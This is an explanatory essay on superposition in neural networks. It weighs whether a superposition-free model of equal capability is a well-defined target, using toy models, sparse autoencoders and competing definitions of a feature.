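# Whether a superposition-free model of equal capability is a well-defined target

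## What superposition is

Superposition is a way for an artificial neural network to store more separate pieces of information in a layer than the layer has numbers to hold them. Researchers ask whether a model could do without superposition and not lose any capability. In asking this, they assume that "the same model without superposition" is well defined, which is disputed.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to weights set in training, and usually ends with a simple non-linear step. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each position in a layer's output list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. A layer with m neurons has width m. Its m activations on one input mark a point in an m-dimensional space,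 called the layer's activation space.

A neural network would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. Some neurons in image models come close to this, but the paper reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a polysemantic neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

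### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a passage being in French. This idea has proved hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, but conceded that it is slightly circular and thought it unwise to commit to a definition early. The dispute over whether a superposition-free model is a well-defined target starts with this unsettled definition.

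Most work on the subject supposes that a network stores a feature along a direction in activation space. If the features have values f₁, f₂, … fₙ on some input, and their directions are w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the layer's activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

This is the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence includes an old observation about word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis only requires the step from features to activations to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input.

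An m-dimensional space can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions, which overlap slightly. If n directions of unit length share m dimensions, with n larger than m, at least one pair must have an inner product (the usual measure of overlap, which is zero at right angles) of size √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.04.

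Overlap between feature directions causes errors in reading feature values. The obvious way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. For unit-length directions, this gives fᵢ plus an interference term for every other feature present, equal to that feature's value times its overlap with wᵢ. At an overlap of 0.04, a single interference term hardly matters, but hundreds of them together can outweigh fᵢ.

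Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, and if all the features are sparse then few are present together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents three features, red, green and blue, in two dimensions by placing them at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue then lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue cancel part of the red. White and black both land on the origin. If only mixtures of at most two of the three are allowed, which excludes salmon and white, every remaining colour has its own point. For a network, the corresponding condition is that the number of features present at once stays far below m, while n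 may be far above m.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to represent more features than it has dimensions, without any instruction to do so. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than others. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the final ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, choosing the most important ones, however sparse the data were.

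### Two features in one neuron

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works out the smallest case in closed form, and this case shows why the ReLU matters. A layer with one neuron represents two features. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), so there are four possible inputs. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) reads back the first feature, and ReLU(−h) reads back the second.

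| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Values read back | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the neuron's value is zero, just as it is when both are absent. The expected total squared error is 2p².

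A network can avoid superposition by using its one neuron for the first feature and always reporting the second as absent. It errs by 1 whenever the second feature is present, so its expected error is p. At p = 0.01, that is 50 times the expected error of the network that shares the neuron between both features (0.01 versus 0.0002). The advantage of sharing shrinks as the features become more common and vanishes at p = 1/2.

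A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, cannot achieve this advantage. Readouts are usually evaluated by R², which is one minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the variance of the feature. A perfect readout has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), and h, as the difference of two independent features, has variance 2p(1 − p). Half of the variance in h therefore comes from the other feature, and a linear readout cannot distinguish the first feature turning on from the second turning off. The best linear R² is exactly 1/2 for each feature, for any p. The ReLU readout has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

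The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, for a total error of p(1 − p) across the two features. A network that stores only the first feature and outputs the average for the second has the same total error. Sharing the neuron therefore gains nothing without a non-linear step. This agrees with a more general argument by Elhage and colleagues that a linear model never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

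They also trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these settings, the network represented only the first feature, both features in the same dimension, or only the second. The change from one outcome to another was abrupt.

### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they also occur without it, so they are not a reliable sign of superposition. Suppose two features, with values f₁ and f₂, each have their own neuron, so that their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so each feature can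 be read without interference from the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly.

The overlap between two feature directions stays the same under any rotation, but what a neuron responds to depends on the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons.

Mixed neurons can also arise without rotation. Bricken and colleagues describe a model that has to predict the next word using a single on-off neuron. Exactly one of four equally likely features is present each time, and each calls for a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain when that feature is present and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed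 neuron gives the lower loss, although no two features have overlapping directions that a readout could separate. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights left several features on the same neuron, in networks with ample room for all of them.

Nobody has measured how much each of these mechanisms contributes to the mixed neurons of a real language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks.

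### A definition in two clauses

The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Fix a tolerance ε, a small positive number. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
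2. a single decoder, meaning one rule that turns the activation vector into estimates of all the feature values, achieves an R² of at least 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

The first clause rules out the rotated pair above. The second rules out overlapping directions from which the feature values can't be recovered. Suppose that in the one-neuron example both features had the direction +1, so that h = f₁ + f₂. An activation of 1 could then come from either feature, and the best any decoder can do is guess one half for both, which gives an R² of 1/2 however rare the features are. These directions overlap as completely as +1 and −1 do. But with +1 and −1, a ReLU decoder can tell from the sign of h which feature is present, and both clauses hold if p is small enough for the chosen ε. Whether the clauses hold can change with the kind of decoder allowed and with the tolerance.

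Elhage and colleagues had used a simpler criterion. In their account, a layer exhibits superposition if WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between feature directions, has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features (n) than dimensions (m). Suppose two features lie sixty degrees apart in a plane they share with no other feature. They overlap, but their matrix has an inverse, and a linear readout recovers both exactly. The pair therefore counts as superposition under the two clauses but not under the matrix criterion. Under the stricter two-clause definition, a superposition-free model has no overlapping features and needs at least as many dimensions as features.

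Overlap between feature directions can help a network as well as add noise. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with directions that reinforce each other, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The effect was strongest when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. Removing the overlap from such a network at a fixed width would remove this benefit along with the noise.

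### How a sparse autoencoder estimates features

Both clauses assume that someone has listed the features and their directions. The experimenter writes this list for a toy model, but researchers have to estimate it for a trained language model. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the language model's activations.

They first run the large model on a great deal of text and record the activation vector h of one layer, over and over; Bricken and colleagues used eight billion such vectors. The autoencoder's first half, its encoder, multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU or a similar threshold. The result is a list of D numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent. The second half assigns each latent a direction in the layer's activation space, and adds up these directions in proportion to the latents'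 values, together with a fixed offset, to produce an approximation ĥ of the original vector. Training adjusts both halves so as to lower

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (a penalty on the active latents).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards using few latents at a time, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The penalty was originally the sum of the latents' values. Some newer designs count the active latents instead, including the one that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used on the Qwen3 language models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

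Researchers hope that if the features are sparse and lie along directions, each latent will represent one feature. They can then name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. Older factor analysis methods are unsuitable because they return at most m directions, and the goal is to find more than m.

Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because finding the best sparse combination exactly is a very hard computational problem, and a powerful algorithm might extract features that the large model itself cannot use. They thought an encoder resembling one of the model's own layers was about as strong as it should be.

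The researcher chooses the dictionary size, D. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early paper from 2023, sets D to the layer's width (512 and 1,024 in its two main models) times a ratio chosen in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and based most of their analysis on one with 4,096. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the smallest of their models, and also fixed targets of 80 or 160 latents active at once. The training objective contains no term that compares D with n, the number of features the layer really has, and Shi and colleagues distinguish the two. They also warn that a sparse autoencoder will return a reconstruction even when the layer's features violate its assumptions. As D grows, several narrower latents may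 replace one.

### What the target would have to be

In the one-neuron example, "the same model without superposition" has a plain meaning. The example stipulates two features. Adding a second neuron, so that each feature has its own, reduces the error from 2p² to zero.

In a trained network, the features are not specified in advance. The layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied might hold 4,096 features, or 131,072, or some number that none of their dictionaries matched, and the width of a superposition-free counterpart would depend on that number. Some of the features may not be single directions, and it is unclear what keeping those from overlapping would involve. Equal capability also needs a definition, since even the two-neuron counterpart does strictly better than the original on the one input in ten thousand (at p = 0.01) where both features occur together.

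Elhage and colleagues proposed that a real network noisily simulates a larger, imagined network with a neuron for every feature. If each model had exactly one such larger network, that network would be the obvious candidate for a superposition-free model of equal capability. What would have to be true for that description to fit only one network?

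## The case that the target is well defined

Elhage and colleagues make the strongest case that the description fits only one network. They hypothesize that a trained network is a lossy compression of an imagined larger network, which represents exactly the same features without interference. "The same model without superposition" then means that larger network. Its width is n, the number of features in the trained network, so nobody has to choose it. The trained network determines n even if nobody has counted the features.

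### Doing the work of a larger network

The hypothesis covers computation as well as storage. If a network had to separate a layer's overlapping features before using them, the larger network would describe only what that layer stores. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute with features while they overlap by training small networks to output the absolute value of each feature. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

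They then trained networks on 100 features with only 40 neurons, where the exact solution takes 200. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always present, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present on 1% of inputs, a fair number of neurons served several, and at 0.1% all of them did. These last networks still gave a useful approximation of the absolute value for more features than they had neurons, and one particular larger network computes the same function exactly.

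The errors have structure. In one arrangement that training produced, a neuron takes in two features with weights such as 2 and −1/2 and passes them on with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature comes out at its correct size, but the first leaks into the second's output with a strength of 2 × 2 = 4, while the second leaks into the first's with a strength of only 1/4. Another neuron then inhibits the second output strongly enough to push the leak below zero, and the final ReLU removes it. The imagined larger network has no leak to remove, so it has no counterpart to this second neuron.

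So the hypothesis allows parts of the real network to have no match in the larger one, as long as those parts are noise or machinery for controlling noise. In the discussion under the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reads the toy-model picture this way and thinks that a structure that clearly serves the network's algorithm but can't be described by feature directions would be strong evidence against it. The helpful overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained is a mild case of the same difficulty.

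### Three definitions of a feature

The larger network has "the same features" as the real one, so the target can be no better defined than the idea of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had reasons for preferring the last of their three working definitions of a feature, and left features that need several dimensions to an appendix.

*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like features, whereas cat + car and cat − car look like mixtures of features, yet all four are functions of the input. The same features also form reliably in different models, which suggests that they are special.

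Defining a feature as a property that humans can understand fits all the examples that motivated the idea, but it leaves out too much. If AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, discovered an important chemical structure, that structure would be a feature even if people didn't understand it at first.

*Toy Models of Superposition* works with a definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network "will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curved edges, qualify because they recur across sufficiently sophisticated vision models. For properties that researchers have so far seen only in polysemantic neurons, the hope is that a large enough model would give each one its own neuron.

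This third definition gives the strongest support to the claim that the target is well defined, because it depends on what networks do rather than on what a researcher finds meaningful. An obscure chemical structure counts as a feature if large networks give it a neuron, and cat + car does not if they give cats and cars separate neurons. The definition also refers to a larger network, so saying that a small network represents a certain feature means that some larger network has a neuron for it.

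In a footnote they define a feature more exactly as something that would get a dedicated neuron in a large enough model. They compare this to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus, because one first fixes the feature and then looks for a model size, just as one fixes a tolerance and then looks for a distance that meets it. They concede that this helps with curve detectors but not with the much more common case of features that researchers only hypothesise about or observe in superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives figures that suggest how common that case is. GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the about 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, or under 2%. A better explainer might raise the number, but neurons clean enough to identify a feature directly seem to be a small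 minority.

### Where the features are known

In a toy model the larger network is not imaginary. Elhage and colleagues start from a vector x of n numbers, which they describe as the activations of the idealised larger model, with one feature per neuron. The toy network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector of m numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstructs the original as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

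where b is a list of constants. The columns of W are the feature directions. The experimenter therefore has the full list of features, their values on every input, and n. To build the superposition-free counterpart, one only has to keep x and skip the compression.

A toy network may drop some of the features in its data, so the target's size depends on whether we count all the features or only the represented ones. A feature's column of W has a length close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 otherwise, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. For the network with five features in two dimensions, each absent 80% of the time, the count is four. "Exactly the same features" therefore still specifies a definite target, a network with four neurons, although the data contained five features.

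In the web version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues say that sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" of their toy model, and more than a useful interpretation after the fact. That is fair, but it holds because they put the features in by hand, which they give as the reason toy models can be studied at all. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, by a former interpretability researcher, makes the same point about the wider literature. Much theoretical work simply assumes that features exist, and as far as the researcher knows, the only features that anyone can definitively call the true units of a network's computation come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. Toy models therefore prove only that the target can be exactly defined.

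### Enumerating features and unfolding activations

For trained networks, Elhage and colleagues tie the target to the task of listing every feature of the network. They want such a list for safety because it would support claims about everything a model represents, for example that no feature related to deception takes part in a given computation. They argue that listing the features is equivalent to "unfolding" the activations, which means converting each activation vector of the real network into the one the larger network would have on the same input. They call any method that achieves this a "solution to superposition", whether it trains a new model or analyses an existing one.

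If each neuron in the larger network stands for one feature, listing the neurons lists the features. To get from the list to the larger network, the argument relies on compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that deals with recovering many numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If the feature directions are known, one can look for the smallest set of features whose directions, suitably scaled, add up to a given activation vector h. If the features are sparse enough, this set is usually the right one. The scaling factors for all n features, most of them zero, then form the activation vector of the larger network.

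The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how unfolding works and how it fails. If each feature is independently present on 10% of inputs, then at most one is present about 92% of the time. In those cases h is either zero or lies exactly along one of the five directions, and the unfolding is perfect. Suppose instead that two features that are not neighbours on the pentagon are both present with value 1. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, and their sum has length 0.62 and points exactly along the direction of the feature between them. The unfolding then gives that middle feature a value of 0.62 and misses the two that are present. Elhage and colleagues therefore claim only that unfolding works with high probability.

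Compressed sensing also limits how many features a layer can hold in recoverable form. To recover any k non-zero values out of n, a layer needs a width of at least some constant times k log(n/k). If each feature is present with probability p, then k is about pn, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ constant × n p log(1/p).

For a fixed p, the number of recoverable features is therefore at most proportional to the width of the layer. This supports the case for a definite target because it makes the larger network finite. But the bound rises quickly as features get rarer, allowing 500 times as many per dimension if features are present on one input in a million instead of one in a thousand. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that the models read), so very rare features are probably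 plentiful. They also warn that the connection between the bound and their toy model is not entirely straightforward.

The equivalence has two weak points. First, the larger network is definite if the list is, but the equivalence supplies neither. Elhage and colleagues note that a monosemantic model has its feature count built in, whereas someone who searches an ordinary model for directions must also work out how many to look for. Second, unfolding recovers activations but not the weights that compute one layer from the previous one. Shi and colleagues report a result of Adler and Shavit (2024) on certain families of sparse tasks with true-or-false answers. A network of fixed depth that can compute every task in a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. So a complete list of what a layer stores doesn't determine how the larger network would compute it.

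### Sharp transitions

The larger network could be well defined but impossible to obtain by training, if training can only reduce superposition and not remove it. Elhage and colleagues take the abrupt changes in their toy models as a sign that superposition can be removed entirely.

In the one-neuron example, sharing the neuron gave an expected error of 2p², and using it only for the first feature gave p. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, with I no greater than 1, these become (1 + I)p² and Ip. Sharing is then better when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is 1/2 when the features are equally important and 1/11, or about 0.09, when the second is one tenth as important as the first.

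The best arrangement gives the second feature the direction −1 on the sparse side of the threshold and no direction on the dense side. It jumps from one to the other without a stage of slight overlap, so superposition is completely absent on the dense side. Elhage and colleagues did the corresponding calculation for their own toy model, comparing three arrangements, and found the same kind of jump in networks they trained. They concluded that "there may exist a regime for every model where it has no superposition", and that the main question is what must be given up to reach it.

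Some of this sharpness comes from the method, because a comparison between three fixed arrangements can only produce jumps. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher invited to comment, solved the same two-feature case for all possible weights, leaving out the constants. He found that one transition was discontinuous, but in another the best weights changed smoothly with sparsity. Even if every feature does jump, a large model has many features with different thresholds, and it leaves superposition only when its last feature has crossed its threshold. In the absolute-value networks, the number of polysemantic neurons increased gradually as the features became sparser.

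A bigger difficulty is that p and I mostly come from the data and the task, so a developer has to move the model across the threshold some other way. Elhage and colleagues suggest changing the activation function, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that replicated their experiments, found that the map of transitions varied considerably with the function. Elhage and colleagues also suggest a training penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss, and they interpret it as removing the features whose importance is below some cutoff. A network that loses superposition this way has fewer features than before, as in the one-neuron example.

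The jumps are therefore decent evidence that some superposition-free model exists at any given width. The target, however, must also keep every feature, which takes more neurons. Elhage and colleagues do not consider this a fatal problem, because they see computation as the real constraint on a model, and a neuron that is usually inactive need not use much of it.

### Whether the definition is circular

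A LessWrong poster objected, in *in the context of ai interp what is a feature exactly*, that the third definition only moves the problem, because one still has to know what a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. The objection is more serious when the definition has to specify a target. A superposition-free model has a neuron for every feature, and a feature is whatever a sufficiently large model has a neuron for. If nothing else constrains the two ideas, any large network counts as superposition-free. Suppose a large vision model has a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. One researcher counts two features on one neuron, and another replies that "cat face or car front" must be a feature, because a large network has a neuron for it.

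The word "reliably" settles some of these cases. If the mixture resulted from random starting weights, another training run would probably pair cats with something else, so the mixture is not a feature. Cat faces would be a feature if they got their own neuron in run after run. Researchers can check this without already having a list of features, and curve detectors do recur across runs. The circularity is therefore not a problem for features of this kind.

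For the rest, the definition depends on a prediction about networks that nobody has trained. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* says this prediction assumes that "properties of the input" really exist and that a sufficiently large network would devote a single unit to each. Either assumption could be false. In a later review of the essay, its author wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis is wrong, mainly because of a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This argument counts most against the idea that features carry human meanings, which the third definition doesn't need. The author finds a version that is agnostic about meaning more defensible, though still doubtful.

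Elhage and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by saying that the definition is provisional, and they cite a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on the value of rethinking definitions. The team has since revised its account. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the definition of a linear representation in *Toy Models of Superposition* as confusing and revisits it in light of work on multidimensional features. Revising definitions is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it is weaker as a defence of the target, because n and the superposition-free model change whenever the definition does.

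### How large is sufficiently large

The order of the steps in the third definition matters. The target seems to require a single size at which every feature has its own neuron. This does not follow from the fact that, for each feature, there is some size at which that feature has its own neuron.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trained layer of width M gives each of its M/2 most important features its own neuron and stores the next 2M features in superposition on the other half of its neurons. Every feature then gets its own neuron at some width. The 1,000th most important feature, for example, gets one once the width reaches 2,000. Yet at every width, 80% of the represented features are in superposition. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues believe that arbitrarily large models can still keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. They also often imagine infinitely many features,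 with importance falling towards zero, and in that case no finite network has a neuron for each of them.

The case for a definite target still holds if one counts only the features of the network at hand. In the illustration, a layer of width 512 has 256 features on their own neurons and 1,024 in superposition, so its superposition-free counterpart has 1,280 neurons. Training a bigger model would not produce this counterpart. A trained layer of width 2,560 would have a neuron for each of the 1,280 features, but it would store another 5,120 features in superposition. The counterpart would therefore have to be constructed from a list of features, and bigger trained networks only provide evidence about which features belong on the list.

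That evidence has to be consistent, however. Suppose one vision model has a neuron for dogs, and a model ten times as wide has a neuron for each of a hundred breeds but none for dogs in general. A smaller network has one direction that is active for every dog. That direction counts as one feature by the first model and perhaps a hundred by the second, so n depends on which larger network we use, even though the small network is the same. If networks kept dividing properties as they grew, there would be no natural size at which to call one "sufficiently large".

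At the far end of this process, the network has one neuron for each example. The essay on generic "features" describes a network that sorts images of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and that researchers have examined on twenty images. Two features (colour and shape), four (one for each type of object) or twenty (one for each image) can each account for most of its behaviour. The essay suggests that a sparse autoencoder might move from two to four to twenty as its dictionary grows. If ever larger networks did the same, the limit would be a lookup table with no superposition. It would be right about all twenty images, but few people would call it the same model, because it would have no answer for a twenty-first.

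The evidence on whether real networks behave like this comes mostly from sparse autoencoders of different sizes. A stopping rule would also end the regress. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes that a unit is monosemantic if it corresponds to a single variable with a causal role in the model's computation, and if dividing it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of grain. Under this rule, "dog" stays a single unit if splitting it into breeds does not improve the explanation. The causal condition depends only on the network, but the person asking chooses the level of grain, and a finer grain can give a larger n.

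### A weak model as ground truth

Elhage and colleagues also have a practical reply to these objections. They think researchers can probably make some kind of superposition-free model, but that making one that performs well is harder. Even a model that performs poorly would be useful, because its neurons could provide the ground truth that trained networks lack.

Researchers could train a superposition-free model to match an ordinary model's capability on the same data, list the features its neurons represent, and look for a matching direction in the ordinary model for each feature. They could also train several superposition-free models with different random starts and widths, and compare the lists. If the lists agreed, that would be direct evidence that the data and the task determine the features. If wider models kept producing finer lists, the regress to ever finer features would be real.

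Two things limit what this could settle. To confirm that the reference model is free of superposition, someone has to judge that each neuron responds to one thing, which relies on human understanding, as the second definition does. Also, a model that performs poorly probably represents fewer features. If a penalty on activations removed the superposition, the missing features would be the least important ones. The toy networks put those features into superposition first, so the reference list would be least complete where an ordinary model uses superposition most.

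## The case that it is defined only relative to a list of features

The opposing view relies on the wording of Prieto and colleagues' two-clause definition, which makes superposition a property of a set of features. Nobody can apply the definition to a network without first specifying that set. Whether a network has superposition therefore depends on the set chosen, and changing the set can change the answer even if every weight stays the same.

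If this is right, "the same model without superposition" describes a different network for each list of features, and a trained network does not include such a list.

### Three languages or two coordinates

Suppose that a layer with two neurons records the language of a passage. It has three features, French, German and Spanish, each with the value 1 or 0. No passage mixes languages, so at most one feature is present at a time. The network stores them along three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

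- French: (1, 0)
- German: (−1/2, √3/2)
- Spanish: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of these directions have an inner product of −1/2, so the features overlap, but a ReLU readout still recovers all three values exactly. On a French passage, the inner products of the activation vector with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. German and Spanish work the same way. A passage in any other language leaves the vector at the origin, so all three readings are zero. Shi and colleagues analyse the same triangle and point out that recovery is exact however strong the one active feature is. Both clauses of the definition hold, so the layer is in superposition, with n = 3 and m = 2. Its superposition-free counterpart needs three neurons.

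The same activations have another description. Call the activations of the two neurons a and b. In terms of the three language features, they are

a = French − (German + Spanish)/2

b = (√3/2) × (German − Spanish).

The value of a is 1 for French, −1/2 for German or Spanish, and 0 for anything else. The value of b is about 0.87 for German, about −0.87 for Spanish, and 0 otherwise. Both are properties of the input, and together they determine the language. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, and each value can be read directly from one coordinate. Relative to a list of just a and b, the layer has two features in two dimensions and no superposition, so it is its own superposition-free counterpart.

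The second description loses no information because the three language features can't vary independently. Only four inputs are possible, and two numbers are enough to tell them apart. These two coordinates aren't unique, since any rotation of the axes gives another pair that works equally well.

Sparsity looks like a better tie-breaker than the intuition that "German" is a more natural feature than "German rather than Spanish". Elhage and colleagues rejected what humans find natural as a definition of a feature. If each language occurs on 1% of inputs, an average of 0.03 features are active on the three-language list and 0.05 on the two-coordinate list. The sum of their absolute values averages 0.03 on the first list and about 0.037 on the second. The usual sparse autoencoder penalties, on the number of active features and on the sum of their absolute values, are therefore both lower for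 the three-language list, which most people would choose.

### Six features or nine

In other cases, sparsity favours a list that most people would reject. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) use the same example. Suppose that a network represents coloured shapes in a layer with six neurons, one for each colour (red, green or blue) and one for each shape (circle, square or triangle), and that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Relative to these six features, the layer has no superposition.

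The list could instead contain the nine combinations of color and shape. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of the blue and square directions, which is the layer's activation for a blue square. The direction for "blue circle" also uses the blue neuron, so the two have an inner product of 1/2 once both are scaled to length 1. A decoder can read off "blue square" by adding the activations of the blue and square neurons, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 for a blue square and 0 for every other shape. Every combination overlaps with four others, but a single decoder recovers all nine without error. Relative to this list, the same six neurons hold nine features in superposition, and the superposition-free counterpart has nine neurons.

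The nine-item list is also sparser, with one active item per input instead of two. Leask and colleagues conclude that the sparsity penalty makes large autoencoders more likely to learn combinations. Smith doubts that such a list amounts to understanding, and compares it to a number system invented by a character in a Borges story, in which every number has its own name.

Whether an input has the third colour follows from whether it has either of the other two, and the same is true of shape, so a shorter list of four numbers also describes all nine inputs. The same weights therefore have a feature count of four, six or nine, depending on the list.

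### Lists that are always available

Two kinds of feature list exist for every layer, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether it has superposition. One kind contains m directions at right angles. The neurons provide such a list, with "the activation of neuron 1", "the activation of neuron 2" and so on as the features. These features are functions of the input, and anyone can read them exactly. Relative to this list, every trained network is already a superposition-free model.

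The other kind contains far more than m directions. Smith mentions a remark by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a wide enough sparse autoencoder could learn one latent for each datapoint. The features would then be "the input is example 1", "the input is example 2" and so on, each with the activation vector of its example as its direction. If the vectors are all different, a decoder that can look them up recovers every feature perfectly. If they also have the same length, a ReLU readout is enough, because a vector's inner product with itself is larger than with any other vector of that length. Bricken and colleagues collected eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, which would give over 15 million features per dimension.

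Nobody defends either list as a description of what a network represents. The argument includes them because the two clauses don't exclude them. Excluding them requires an extra assumption, whether based on human judgement, sparsity or the neurons of a larger network, and the examples above show that reasonable assumptions can disagree.

### Decoder, tolerance and inputs

Fixing the list is not enough, because the recoverability clause leaves three more choices open. Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the packing degree, which is the number of recoverable features per dimension:

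packing degree = (largest number of features that satisfy both clauses) / m.

The value depends on the allowed class of decoders, the tolerated error (ε) and how often the features occur. The table shows the measure's value for the one-neuron example, with the same weights in every row.

| Probability of each feature | Tolerance ε | Packing degree, ReLU readout | Packing degree, linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
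| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU readout's R² falls from about 0.99 to about 0.89 between the two probabilities, while the linear readout's stays at 1/2. So if the tolerance is below 1/2 and the features are rare enough for the ReLU readout to meet it, the neuron holds two features under the ReLU readout and none under the linear one.

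A layer with no superposition and a layer whose overlapping features are unreadable both have a packing degree of 0. Two features on two separate neurons, for example, score 0 because they do not overlap and so fail the first clause.

This affects the target as well as the measurement. Suppose the superposition-free model has to keep every feature the original represents, where a feature is represented if a decoder can recover it within the tolerance. The one-neuron network then has a two-neuron counterpart under the ReLU readout, but under the linear readout at a tight tolerance there are no features to keep.

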